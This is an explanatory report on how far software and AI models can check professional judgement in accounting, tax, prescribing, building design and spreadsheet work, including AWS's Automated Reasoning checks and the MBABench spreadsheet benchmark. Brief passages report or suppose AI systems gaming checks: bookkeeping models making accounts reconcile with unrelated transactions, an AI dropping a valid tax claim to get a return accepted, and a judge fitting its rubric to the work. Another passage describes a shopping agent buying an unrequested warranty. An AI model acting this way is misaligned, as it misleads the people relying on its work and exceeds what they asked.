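| Discount rate | Growth rate | Value | Impairment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $1,250,000 | None |
| 11% | 2% | $1,111,111 | $88,889 |
| 10% | 1% | $1,111,111 | $88,889 |
| 11% | 1% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

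The arithmetic is correct in every row, so if an AI system had prepared the first row, recalculating it would not reveal a mistake. A manager who wanted to avoid reporting a loss could deliberately produce the same row.

A dispute over an estimate can raise or lower reported profit. In 2023 the Australian regulator ASIC questioned how Link Group, a financial services company, had valued one of its businesses and accounted for a settlement with the UK's financial regulator. ASIC announced that Link would restate its results. The company's half-year loss rose from A$410.1 million to A$460.5 million, but its full-year loss fell from A$417.7 million to A$248.9 million, according to Capital Brief's *Link restates results after ASIC audit*. A check only for overstated profits would have missed the larger correction, which was to the full-year loss.

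### When development costs become an asset

A company that designs a new product has to decide when to start recording its spending as an asset instead of an expense. Under IAS 38, the international standard on intangible assets, research is always an expense. Development spending counts as an asset from the date the company can show that the project is technically feasible, that the result will probably bring in money, and that the company intends to finish the project, has the resources to do so, can use or sell the result, and can measure the cost reliably.

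Suppose a manufacturer spends $50,000 a month for a year designing an electric forklift. It has a working prototype at the end of March and a first order at the end of September. If the managers decide that the project met all the conditions for an asset in March, they record the remaining nine months of spending, $450,000, as an asset. If they decide that only the order made sales probable, they record three months, $150,000. Choosing the earlier date makes the year's profit $300,000 higher.

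The difference reverses in later years. If the forklift goes on sale in January and the company spreads the asset's cost over three years, it records an expense of $150,000 a year with the earlier date and $50,000 a year with the later one. Total expenses over the four years are $600,000 either way, but a lender who looks only at the first year sees expenses that are $300,000 lower with the earlier date.

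### What software can test

Software can check much of the work around each of these decisions:

| Decision | Software can test whether | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Gross or net revenue | every sale has a contract, the commission is the price less the amount owed to the supplier, identical contracts get the same treatment, and the notes to the accounts explain the policy | the company controls the goods, and which terms of the contract matter most |
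| Impairment | the forecast covers every part of the business, the formula is right, the rates match last year's, and the notes disclose them | the forecast and the rates are reasonable |
| Development costs | each cost belongs to the project and falls after the chosen date, and each condition has a document to support it | the project really was feasible and likely to pay on that date |

An automatic check that compares assumptions with last year's is useful but easy to misread, because it only detects changes. It will pass a company that keeps its discount rate at 10% after interest rates have risen sharply, and flag one that correctly raises its rate. It will also pass a reseller that has always recorded revenue gross, whether or not that is correct. A person has to ask why an assumption or method changed, or why it didn't.

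An AI model can do more than fixed rules here, because it can read a contract and list who ships the goods, who sets the price and who bears the cost of returns. S&W's *AI can draft the paper. Management owns the judgement* recommends using AI for such first drafts and having specialists review them. S&W sells that review, so its advice is not neutral, but it identifies a real risk that the analysis may address the wrong accounting question if somebody leaves a contract term out of the model's input. For example, a side letter that lets the company return unsold desks to the makers could change the treatment, and a reviewer who sees only the main contract and the model's draft would not know about the letter.

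### Rules and standards

The people who write accounting requirements could remove many of these judgements by writing stricter rules. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), analyses when that is worthwhile. In Kaplow's terms, a rule's content is decided before anybody acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, when somebody applies it to what happened, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. An accounting standard such as IFRS 15 can contain both kinds of requirement.

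A detailed rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 to write and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $10,000 to write and $500 to apply. For 100 cases, the standard is cheaper, at $60,000 against $101,000. For 1,000 cases, the rule is cheaper, at $110,000 against $510,000. They break even at about 184 cases, so rules suit situations that come up often and in much the same form.

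If an AI model cut the cost of applying the standard from $500 to $20, the break-even point would rise to 9,000 cases, and standards would make sense in far more situations. This assumes that the model applies the standard as well as the accountant did.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act in line with a rule, because they can find out cheaply in advance what it requires. Lease accounting shows how this can go wrong. For decades, a US company that leased equipment had to record the lease as an asset and a debt if it met any one of four tests:

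- the present value of the payments was at least 90% of the equipment's value;
- the lease lasted at least 75% of the equipment's useful life;
- the company could buy the equipment cheaply at the end;
- the company became the owner at the end.

If it met none of them, the lease stayed off the balance sheet, and the company simply recorded each payment as rent.

These tests were well suited to a fixed-rule check, but companies could easily design leases to fall just short of them. For example, suppose a company leases a machine for seven years and pays at the end of each year. The machine is worth $100,000 and has a useful life of ten years. At an interest rate of 8%, payments of $17,300 have a present value of $90,070, which puts the lease on the balance sheet, where lenders see about $90,000 of debt. Lowering the payments to $17,200 reduces the present value to $89,550 and keeps the lease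 off the balance sheet.

Companies designed leases to fall just short of these thresholds. In June 2005, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that lease terms clustered just below them, so companies accounted very differently for deals with similar economic effects. A check of these leases against the four tests would have found nothing wrong. The report, as quoted in the finance magazine CFO, described leasing as "an industry unto itself". According to a summary by the lawyer Cydney Posner, it estimated that US companies may have had about $1.25 trillion of committed lease payments that did not appear as debt on their balance sheets. That total overstates the avoidance, because some of the leases would have been short ones that nobody had designed to avoid the tests.

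Later standards mostly removed the reason for avoiding the tests. Under IFRS 16, which took effect in 2019, a company that leases equipment puts nearly all of its leases on the balance sheet, except those for twelve months or less and those for low-value items. The machine above would add about $90,000 of debt at either payment. The new US standard, ASC 842, also puts most leases on the balance sheet but keeps two categories, which affect how the expense is spread over time. It replaces the 75% and 90% thresholds with a "major part" of the equipment's life and "substantially all" of its value. Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840* notes that the US standard-setter has said companies may still use the old thresholds when they apply the new wording.

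Lease accounting still requires judgement. A company that signs a twelve-month lease with an option to renew has to decide whether it is reasonably certain to renew. If it is, the lease counts as longer than twelve months and belongs on the balance sheet.

A standard can also catch arrangements that a simple rule would miss. A company must include any business it controls in its accounts, and the obvious numerical test for control is owning more than half the shares. ASIC's *Financial services company Bell Group Holdings restates 2023 accounts* describes a company that had left out a business in which it held 45.6%. A check set at 50% would have passed the original accounts, but no rival block could outvote the company because the other shareholders were numerous and widely dispersed.

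### Auditing an estimate

Auditors have long had to test figures that have no single right value. Two standards govern most of this work: ISA 540, which applies internationally, and AS 2501, from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Both let auditors use three main approaches, alone or in combination.

An auditor can test how the company made the estimate by examining the method, data and assumptions. For the delivery business, this means recalculating the formula, tracing the $100,000 to a budget and asking what supports a growth rate of 2%. An auditor can also wait for later events. If the company sells the business for $1.05 million two months after the year-end, the price is strong evidence of its value at the year-end, as long as nothing important changed in between.

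The auditor's remaining option is to make an independent estimate, often as a range. Suppose the auditor finds support for discount rates between 10.5% and 11.5% and growth rates between 1.5% and 2%. These rates give values from $1,000,000 to about $1,176,000. The company's figure of $1,200,000 is above this range, so the auditor treats the distance to the nearest end, about $24,000, as the error. If the company reduces its figure to $1,176,000, the auditor can accept it.

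So the auditor has found a definite error without claiming to know the right value. But this approach also allows two companies with identical delivery businesses to report values $176,000 apart and both pass their audits.

A company could exploit this by choosing the favourable end of every range, so auditors have to check estimates together as well as one by one for signs of bias by managers. Under ISA 540 they also compare earlier estimates with what actually happened. A forecast that turns out too high five years in a row needs an explanation, but a single large difference does not prove that last year's figure was unreasonable, because managers could not have known about a later recession. Software can do both comparisons well for every estimate in the accounts, but it cannot choose the range, because deciding that 10.5% is reasonable and 10% is not requires the same kind of judgement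 as the original estimate.

An AI system's estimate can go through the same process as a manager's, but the system needs to record its data and assumptions. An auditor can do little with a figure of $1.25 million alone.

### How much accountants disagree

The software reseller question offers a rare look at experts considering the same facts. Before the Committee settled its answer, it published a draft and received 15 comment letters. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Principal versus Agent* (2022), a staff paper, sorts them:

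| Response to the draft | Letters |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the analysis | 10 |
| Agreed about what the reseller was selling, but wanted a conclusion or more guidance | 2 |
| Took no position on the analysis | 2 |
| Disagreed, and called the reseller a principal | 1 |

Ten of the 15 agreed only that the answer depended on the details, and accountants who agree on that can still classify the same reseller differently. The big firms also disagreed about how much the Committee should say. Deloitte thought the discussion of the indicators might be too definitive without an overall conclusion, and EY worried that it could distract from the question of control. The Indian accountancy institute wanted a clear answer.

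Companies also reacted differently to the final decision. Atea switched to net revenue soon after the Committee's meeting in April 2022. Data#3 still used the gross method in its accounts for the year to June 2023, and changed only after the regulator raised concerns that November. Their contracts may have differed, so the different timing does not prove that either company misread the guidance.

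In the IASB's wider review, some respondents reported seeing companies with similar facts reach different results. One described a business that sells access to another company's video service through its own portal. Some accountants call the business a principal because it controls the customer's access, while others call it an agent because it does not control the videos. But the IASB staff could not easily tell whether such differences came from conflicting interpretations or from real differences between contracts, and investors had not reported any unexpected variation among similar companies.

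This evidence shows that qualified people disagree, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to give many accountants the same contracts and have them decide independently, much as the Stanford researchers had a fourth reviewer regrade legal answers.

### Tests of AI on accounting judgement

Recent tests of AI on accounting mostly leave out questions with more than one defensible answer. *Accounting Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) report, in nearly the same words, that models that handled general multi-step reasoning well did much worse on accounting problems. Both conclude that the models are not ready for dependable professional use. That goes further than their evidence, because each tests only a few models on structured problems that leave out much of real practice. Gupta, Singhania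 and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, built a benchmark around the Indian chartered accountancy qualification and tested six models on it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all six.

Opinion surveys do not measure how often generative AI models are wrong. In research commissioned by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland, 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach incorrect decisions (ICAS, 2026).

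There is a good case that models will come to match experts on these questions. Deciding between gross and net revenue mostly means reading contracts closely and comparing them with a standard, published examples and past decisions, all of which a model can be given. A model could also read all 3,000 of a company's contracts, where a person would read a sample. S&W objects that AI "cannot exercise professional judgement", but offers no test results. Part of the objection is about responsibility, which does stay with the company's managers. Whether a model can weigh the indicators as well as an accountant is a separate question that an experiment could help answer.

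The experiment is hard to score. Suppose 60% of accountants would record a contract gross and 40% would record it net. Two accountants picked at random would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the majority answer would agree with a random accountant 60% of the time, so it would seem to outperform the experts, even though nobody has shown that the majority is right. Using only questions on which all the experts agree would remove the cases that most need judgement. The APEX-Accounting benchmark has a similar problem because accountants wrote its grading criteria. Where the accounting is open to argument, a model's score partly measures whether it argues as those accountants would.

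One way to test a model when more than one answer is defensible is to change a single fact and see whether its answer changes. If the contract is changed to let the desk company redirect a desk to another customer before delivery, the case for gross revenue should get stronger. If only the colour of the desk changes, the answer should stay the same. A model that fails such a test is unreliable whatever the right answer to the original question was, but a model that passes may still give too much weight to the wrong indicator.

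Estimates are easier to score because they can eventually be compared with what happened. A bank has to estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and within a few years it knows how many borrowers failed to pay. Researchers could compare a model's forecasts with those of the bank's own experts over thousands of loans. They would need several years of results, since a single recession can make a careful forecast look wrong. This comparison could show that the model forecasts better than the experts, even if the experts never agreed with each other. But no later event will settle whether the desk company should have recorded $1,000 or $150. A regulator may eventually decide, but it will also be using its own judgement about the same contract.

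## Written rules turned into code for tax, prescribing and building

Many professional rules leave less room for argument than those on revenue or impairment. Tax offices, hospitals and building designers already use software to check whether work follows some of their rules. An expert restates a written rule as conditions on machine-readable data, a programmer codes the conditions, and the software rejects or flags whatever fails them. The same check works on a tax return, prescription or floor plan from an AI system.

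Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design*, quote a suitable rule from UK guidance on health buildings. A waiting area should have a children's play area with 2 m² per child. The number of children is 10% of the number of waiting places, with a minimum of three. As a condition, this becomes:

> play area ≥ 2 m² × (10% of waiting places, or 3 if that is larger)

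A waiting area with 60 places needs a play area of 12 m², and one with 20 places needs 6 m². With 45 places, 10% is 4.5 children, so the play area must be 9 m² if the programmer keeps the fraction and 10 m² if the programmer rounds up to a whole child. The clause has no rounding rule, so the programmer has to decide, perhaps without noticing.

Interpreting rules took up to 30% of the time needed to set up a check in CORENET, a Singaporean project to check building designs (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2022, *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings*). Regulators revise their rules every few years, and experts then have to update the interpretations.

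### Tax returns

More than 95% of individual US tax returns arrived electronically in the 2025 filing season, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of fixed-rule check on electronic returns. One tests whether the file has the required format, and the other applies what the IRS calls business rules, or "reject criteria".

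Thomson Reuters, which sells tax software, gives two examples of rules for Form 1120, the corporate income tax return. If line 8, for capital gains, is not zero, the company must attach the schedule that lists the gains. If the return includes a balance sheet, its total assets must equal the total on the first page. Drake Software's *Form 940/940-PR Error and Reject codes* lists a rule that the filer's zip code must be valid for the state in the address. Some checks compare the return with IRS records, so a return with correct arithmetic can still fail because the company's name does not match.

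The IRS sometimes rejects a correct return. TaxSlayer Pro, another software company, gives the example of a child who files a return to get back tax withheld from wages but forgets to indicate that somebody else can claim them as a dependent. The IRS then rejects the parents' correct claim. The proper remedy is for the child to file an amended return and for the parents to wait until the IRS has processed it. Removing the child from the parents' return is quicker and gets it accepted, but the parents give up a claim they were entitled to make. An AI system told to get the return accepted might do this, much as the bookkeeping models used unrelated transactions to make accounts reconcile.

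Acceptance also doesn't show that a deduction would survive an audit. Suppose the company with the warehouse pays its owner a salary of $900,000 and deducts all of it. The return can pass every business rule if the figure is in the right place and agrees with the attached schedules. But US law allows a deduction only for reasonable pay. A company can't deduct dividends, so owners have a motive to describe profits as salary. If a court decided that only $400,000 was reasonable, the company would owe the 21% corporate tax on the other $500,000, or $105,000.

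The company could also face a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or $21,000. One defence is that it had "substantial authority" for the deduction, meaning that the statutes, regulations, rulings and court decisions in its favour carry substantial weight compared with those against it. The position does not have to be more likely right than wrong. Tax advisers often put the threshold at about a 40% chance of success, but the regulations give no percentage, and two advisers can weigh the same court decisions differently. Software could flag a salary that is unusually high for a company of that size, but somebody would still have to read the cases and compare the owner's work with the work described in them.

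### Prescriptions

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and a drug database. It can flag a dose outside the usual range, a recorded allergy to the drug, or an interaction with another drug the patient takes. If a patient takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, an order for ibuprofen should raise an alert because the combination increases the risk of bleeding.

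Electronic ordering cuts mistakes from illegible handwriting, copying and dose calculation by about half, according to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. Drug interaction alerts have a worse record, because doctors override most of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

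A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. If they did, more than half of the overridden alerts had some effect. But picking a stock reason is also a quick way to dismiss an alert, and the override figures don't show how many doctors followed through.

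False alarms probably explain many of the other overrides. The second review describes a large medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later examination found that 92% of the alerts were clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that with enough practice, dismissing alerts becomes a habit, and doctors then overlook the true ones too. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective rules, which produced 75% fewer alerts.

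Narrower rules can do much better. One alert warns doctors about prescribing NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, to patients with gene variants that slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used an NSAID before, but only about 4% for everyone else. The doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again. If so, adding the patient's history to the rule might remove many of the false alarms, though earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe.

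Hospitals can also make some alerts harder to ignore than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives results for three levels at a specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

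The hospital can't make every alert mandatory, because that would also block correct prescriptions. The alert levels cover different problems, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the level. The hospital had moved alerts about whether a drug suits the patient's condition down to reminders, where they had almost no effect. That check is probably the closest in this system to a doctor's own judgement.

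### Building designs

Architects now draw many buildings as digital models in which each wall, door and room is a labelled object with measurements. Software can test such a model against building rules, but the rules vary greatly in how much work this takes. Solihin and Eastman (2015), in *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development*, divided them into four classes:

| Class | What the software needs | Example |
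|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few facts stated in the model | A clean utility room measures 8 or 12 m² |
| 2 | Simple calculations from those facts | The play area is large enough for the number of waiting places |
| 3 | A more elaborate data structure | The staff rest room has space for 40% of the staff at once |
| 4 | Proof that the design performs as required | The building meets an energy target |

Soliman-Junior and colleagues identified 3,816 requirements in five UK documents that apply to health buildings. They judged that 53% could not become logical rules, usually because the wording calls for an opinion. Of the 1,801 that could, 94% were in class 1, the simplest, 5% were in class 2 and none were in class 4, so complicated logic was rarely the obstacle.

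The guidance recommends an area of 8 or 12 m² for a clean utility room, and software can read the area from the building model. The guidance also states that "adequate sound insulation needs to be considered between different rooms", but this gives no level for software to check. Soliman-Junior and colleagues call this vagueness artificial, because sound is measurable and the guidance could refer to another UK document that already sets acceptable levels. They call the vagueness natural when a requirement covers something nobody can measure directly, such as a "safe and secure" play area.

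The 53% figure depends on the researchers' own reading and could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues found that rules that experts had called uncheckable often turned out to be checkable. For example, one rule requires all patient rooms to be visible from "the nurse station". The word "the" implies that each room already has its own station, so the software needs to test only the view between the two. But one clause that Soliman-Junior and colleagues counted as translatable says that automatic lighting "should be considered" in toilets. Software can check whether the design includes the lighting, but not whether a designer who left it out had considered it and had a good reason.

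Commercial software could check even less. Solibri Model Checker could handle 221 of the 782 requirements (28%) in one of the five documents. When the researchers ran it on the design for a new health centre, it found four rooms that were too small. Its check of corridor widths also wrongly flagged doors, possibly because it treated them as obstacles. The researchers had to guess the cause because the program does not show how it reaches its results.

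*Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) calls converting written rules into machine-readable ones the main bottleneck. AI models can now do part of this work. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) had four models write checking programs for ten building requirements. They measured how often the programs agreed with experts about individual parts of a building, such as a staircase. If only the program or only the experts had assessed a part, they counted it as a disagreement. Agreement averaged 47% when the models had only the written requirement, and 85% when AI agents planned, wrote and repeatedly tested each program against expert-labelled examples. With GPT-5.5, agreement was about 98%, at an average cost of $4.59 per requirement.

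These results are good, but experts had already done much of the interpretation by restating each regulation as a series of unambiguous steps and labelling the examples. The scores also come from the best version of each program that a run produced, and a user might not know which version that was.

### Company policies translated into logic

Companies also have written rules of their own, such as refund policies, and many use chatbots to answer questions about them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates a policy into formal logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the steps:

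1. A language model divides the policy into passages and turns each one into variables and logical rules.
2. People can inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the answer three times into the policy's variables. By default, all three translations must agree.
4. A solver, which is ordinary software that works out what follows from logical rules, determines whether the answer must be true, must be false or depends on something unstated.

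The solver's result is mathematically certain, but only for the rules and the translated answer that it receives.

One of the paper's examples is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits for $0.60 that each cover $1 of the fee, up to half of it, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. There are at least two ways to pay:

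| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Cash still to pay | $32.50 | $23.13 |
| Cost of the credits | | $9.00 |
| Tax | $3.25 | $3.21 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor can get in by using credits, so the chatbot was wrong to rule out entry. The solver found this option, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

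But the result depends on how the language model translated the policy. The translation treats "final expense" as the money the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.13, the visit with credits would cost $35.94, which is over budget. The policy also doesn't specify whether a senior can decline the discount and avoid its $10 processing fee. If declining is allowed, the visit would cost $34.65 with credits. The solver can calculate the result under each reading, but only the park can say which one it meant.

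### What "99% accuracy" measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, give more detail. They tested the service three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. If every verdict other than "valid" counts as a flag, the results were:

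| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 548 | 10 | 558 |
| Correct answers | 962 | 169 | 1,131 |
| Total | 1,510 | 179 | 1,689 |

The check caught 98% of the wrong answers but also flagged 85% of the correct ones. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. The 99.4% figure instead measures what the paper calls soundness, the share of all answers that were not wrongly approved. A check that approved nothing would score 100%. For someone who receives an approved answer, a more useful figure is the error rate among approvals, which was 10 out of 179, or about one in 18.

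An and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do far more harm in regulated industries than unnecessary flags, because the chatbot can revise a flagged answer or pass the question to a person. This is reasonable, but the check flagged about nine answers in ten. In a separate test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, which would still leave more than half for people to handle. A vote of three AI model judges, without formal logic, approved 366 correct answers, about twice as many as the service, and 30 wrong ones, three times as many. The vote still flagged 1,293 answers, only about 14% fewer than the service, so it would not have saved staff much work.

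### Errors in the translation

An airline's refund policy shows how a correct answer can fail the check. The policy first states that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model translated the two passages as separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
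- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated meets both conditions, so the rules contradict each other. The chatbot correctly told such a passenger that a refund was due, but the service classified the situation as impossible. The solver had applied the rules correctly, but the first rule was wrong because it left out the exceptions.

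People then spent several hours correcting the airline's rules. On a test of 62 answers, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because only about a third of the test answers were held back while people made the corrections. Some problems required a decision from the airline. For example, the policy says a passenger may be able to get a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who takes the delayed flight can claim it.

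Reviewing formal rules is hard for people too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules controlling access to cloud computing systems. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% with a tool that described in readable form which requests the rules allowed. A company that shows its experts only the raw logic may therefore get an unreliable sign-off.

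*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checks confidentiality agreements against a company's policy. A language model only answers small questions about the contract, such as whether it contains a particular term, and ordinary software combines the answers under the policy's rules. A reviewer can trace a wrong verdict to one answer or one rule, which is harder when a model reads the whole contract and gives a single verdict. But this method does not make a vague policy precise. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a similar way of turning policies into code, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a fuzzy rule. To code that rule, somebody would have to choose a time limit that the policy does not set.

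### Cases the authors did not foresee

Even a precise and correctly translated rule can be applied to a situation that its writers never considered. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who wants to use a fake doctor's note to submit homework late. If the policy has a variable for whether the student has a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may mark the request as valid. The school could add a variable for fake notes, but that variable would not catch a genuine note for the wrong week.

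An unforeseen case can also cause a false alarm. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to review patients' home medicines when they enter hospital, which also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record. The doctor could see that the reminder was out of place, but the software had no condition to exclude that situation.

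Designers can reduce both problems by allowing verdicts other than pass and fail. Zhang and colleagues recommend "unknown" for missing information. For example, if a rule requires staff to adjust a shower seat between patients and the design does not specify an adjustable seat, failing the design would be premature. The programs that Anand and colleagues tested can return "manual check" for cases that measurements can't settle, such as an ambiguously shaped staircase. These verdicts help only when the software can detect that something is missing or unusual. With the fake doctor's note, every variable has a value and the request meets every condition, so nothing triggers a referral to a person.

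## AI models as judges of professional work

Software can detect an error message in a spreadsheet cell, but no fixed rule can determine whether the row labels would make sense to someone new to the spreadsheet. Researchers increasingly use AI models to judge such questions. Several studies from 2026 compare these AI judges with human experts, and the judges' accuracy depends heavily on what they have to look for.

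### Splitting quality into criteria

If someone asks a model judge whether a spreadsheet is good, the answer is hard to check and harder to act on. A rubric replaces that question with a list of separate criteria, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. Suppose the company with the warehouse asks an AI system for a spreadsheet that spreads the cost of the $48,000 roof over twenty years. A short rubric might look like this:

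| Criterion | Who can grade it |
|---|---|
| The charge for year 5 is $2,400 | Ordinary software |
| The charges add up to $48,000 | Ordinary software |
| The useful life is in one labelled cell that every formula uses | A model judge, because layouts vary |
| Somebody who did not build the spreadsheet can follow its labels | A model judge |
| The notes give a sound reason for choosing twenty years | A model judge can find the reason, but an accountant has to accept it |

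An accountant who disagrees with the result can dispute a single verdict instead of arguing about an overall grade.

Writing a good rubric takes care. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for AI agents that shop, book and fill in forms on websites. Better rubrics alone produced roughly half of the improvement in the judge's agreement with people. When a model wrote the rubric, it often added requirements the task had not stated. When it wrote the rubric and graded the work in one step, it tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. The researchers therefore had the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it saw the work.

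Overlapping criteria can also penalise the same mistake more than once. If the roof spreadsheet wrongly uses a life of 25 years, the yearly charge falls to $1,920 and the profit for every year is wrong. A rubric with a criterion for each of twenty yearly profits would count that one mistake twenty times. It is fairer to penalise the wrong life once and then check whether the later figures follow from it.

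A rubric also can't list everything that might go wrong. An agent sent to buy a laptop may meet every criterion and still buy an unwanted warranty, so Rosset and colleagues added a separate search for unrequested actions.

### Building spreadsheets from scratch

Unclear spreadsheets can be expensive even when the sums are right. When Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led it to buy 179 more assets than it intended. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to explain why it grades more than the final numbers.

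MBABench-2.0, an October 2026 benchmark, has 101 tasks, such as valuing a company or scheduling its debt payments. An agent receives the inputs and instructions and has to build the workbook itself. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. The rubric has 129 criteria: 93 apply to every task, and 36 apply only where relevant. Agents never see the rubric, but they receive house standards that set conventions, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers.

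Ordinary software grades 20 of the criteria, including whether every final answer matches the answer key. A model judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109, because they depend on context or can be met by many layouts. For instance, the unit for a number may be one, two or three cells away from it.

To pass, a workbook must have every final answer right and violate no more than eight criteria in total, with separate limits for each of four levels of importance. Some violations are allowed because the judge wrongly flags 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook meets, so a perfect workbook would get about two false alarms from 109 verdicts. If the errors are independent, about 95% of perfect workbooks would pass with this allowance, compared with about 14% without it.

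The best of 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none. The true share of acceptable workbooks is probably lower, because the judge misses some violations and others fall within the allowance. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the best agent got all the final answers right 59% of the time, so much of the shortfall comes from poor quality rather than wrong answers, as it did when METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. The software around a model greatly affected the pass rate but had much less effect on the accuracy of the numbers.

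### A cost that falls only on weekdays

One of the tasks, DayMonthYear, requires an agent to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, then produce a valuation and answer 130 questions. Some costs are stated as a daily average, but the company pays them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the agent should enter $140 for each weekday. If it enters $100 instead, it records only $500 a week.

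After 52 weeks, the forecast cost is $10,400 too low. Profit and cash are both too high by the same amount, before tax, so the balance sheet still balances every day. The benchmark catches the mistake because it has an answer key. A company that asks for a new forecast has none, so somebody has to notice that the formula does not fit the instructions.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook failed. The workbook had hardcoded dates and a hardcoded ten-year period, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially. Each fault violated a criterion in the most important group, and a workbook can violate at most one of those criteria and pass.

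Poeltl and colleagues also examined every attempt with a wrong final answer and identified the main cause:

| Cause | 12 Claude and GPT agents | 8 other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions or poor professional judgement | 85% | 52% |
| Errors in building or delivering the workbook | 13% | 47% |

One agent misread a payroll schedule and paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Agents also showed poor judgement by repaying debt only from cash and leaving an agreed credit line unused. Building and delivery errors include blank answer cells and formulas that show an error message. Ordinary software can find these without knowing the correct answer. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement, so a simple check cannot find most of their remaining errors.

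### How often the judge was right

Experts graded 12 of the agents' workbooks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the judge's. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated criteria | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Met criteria | 17 | 919 | 936 |
| Total | 209 | 943 | 1,152 |

The judge was right on 96.4% of the criteria, but a judge that passed everything would have been right on 81%, because the workbooks met most of the criteria. The judge missed 11.1% of the violations, or about two in each workbook, which is a more useful measure than its overall accuracy.

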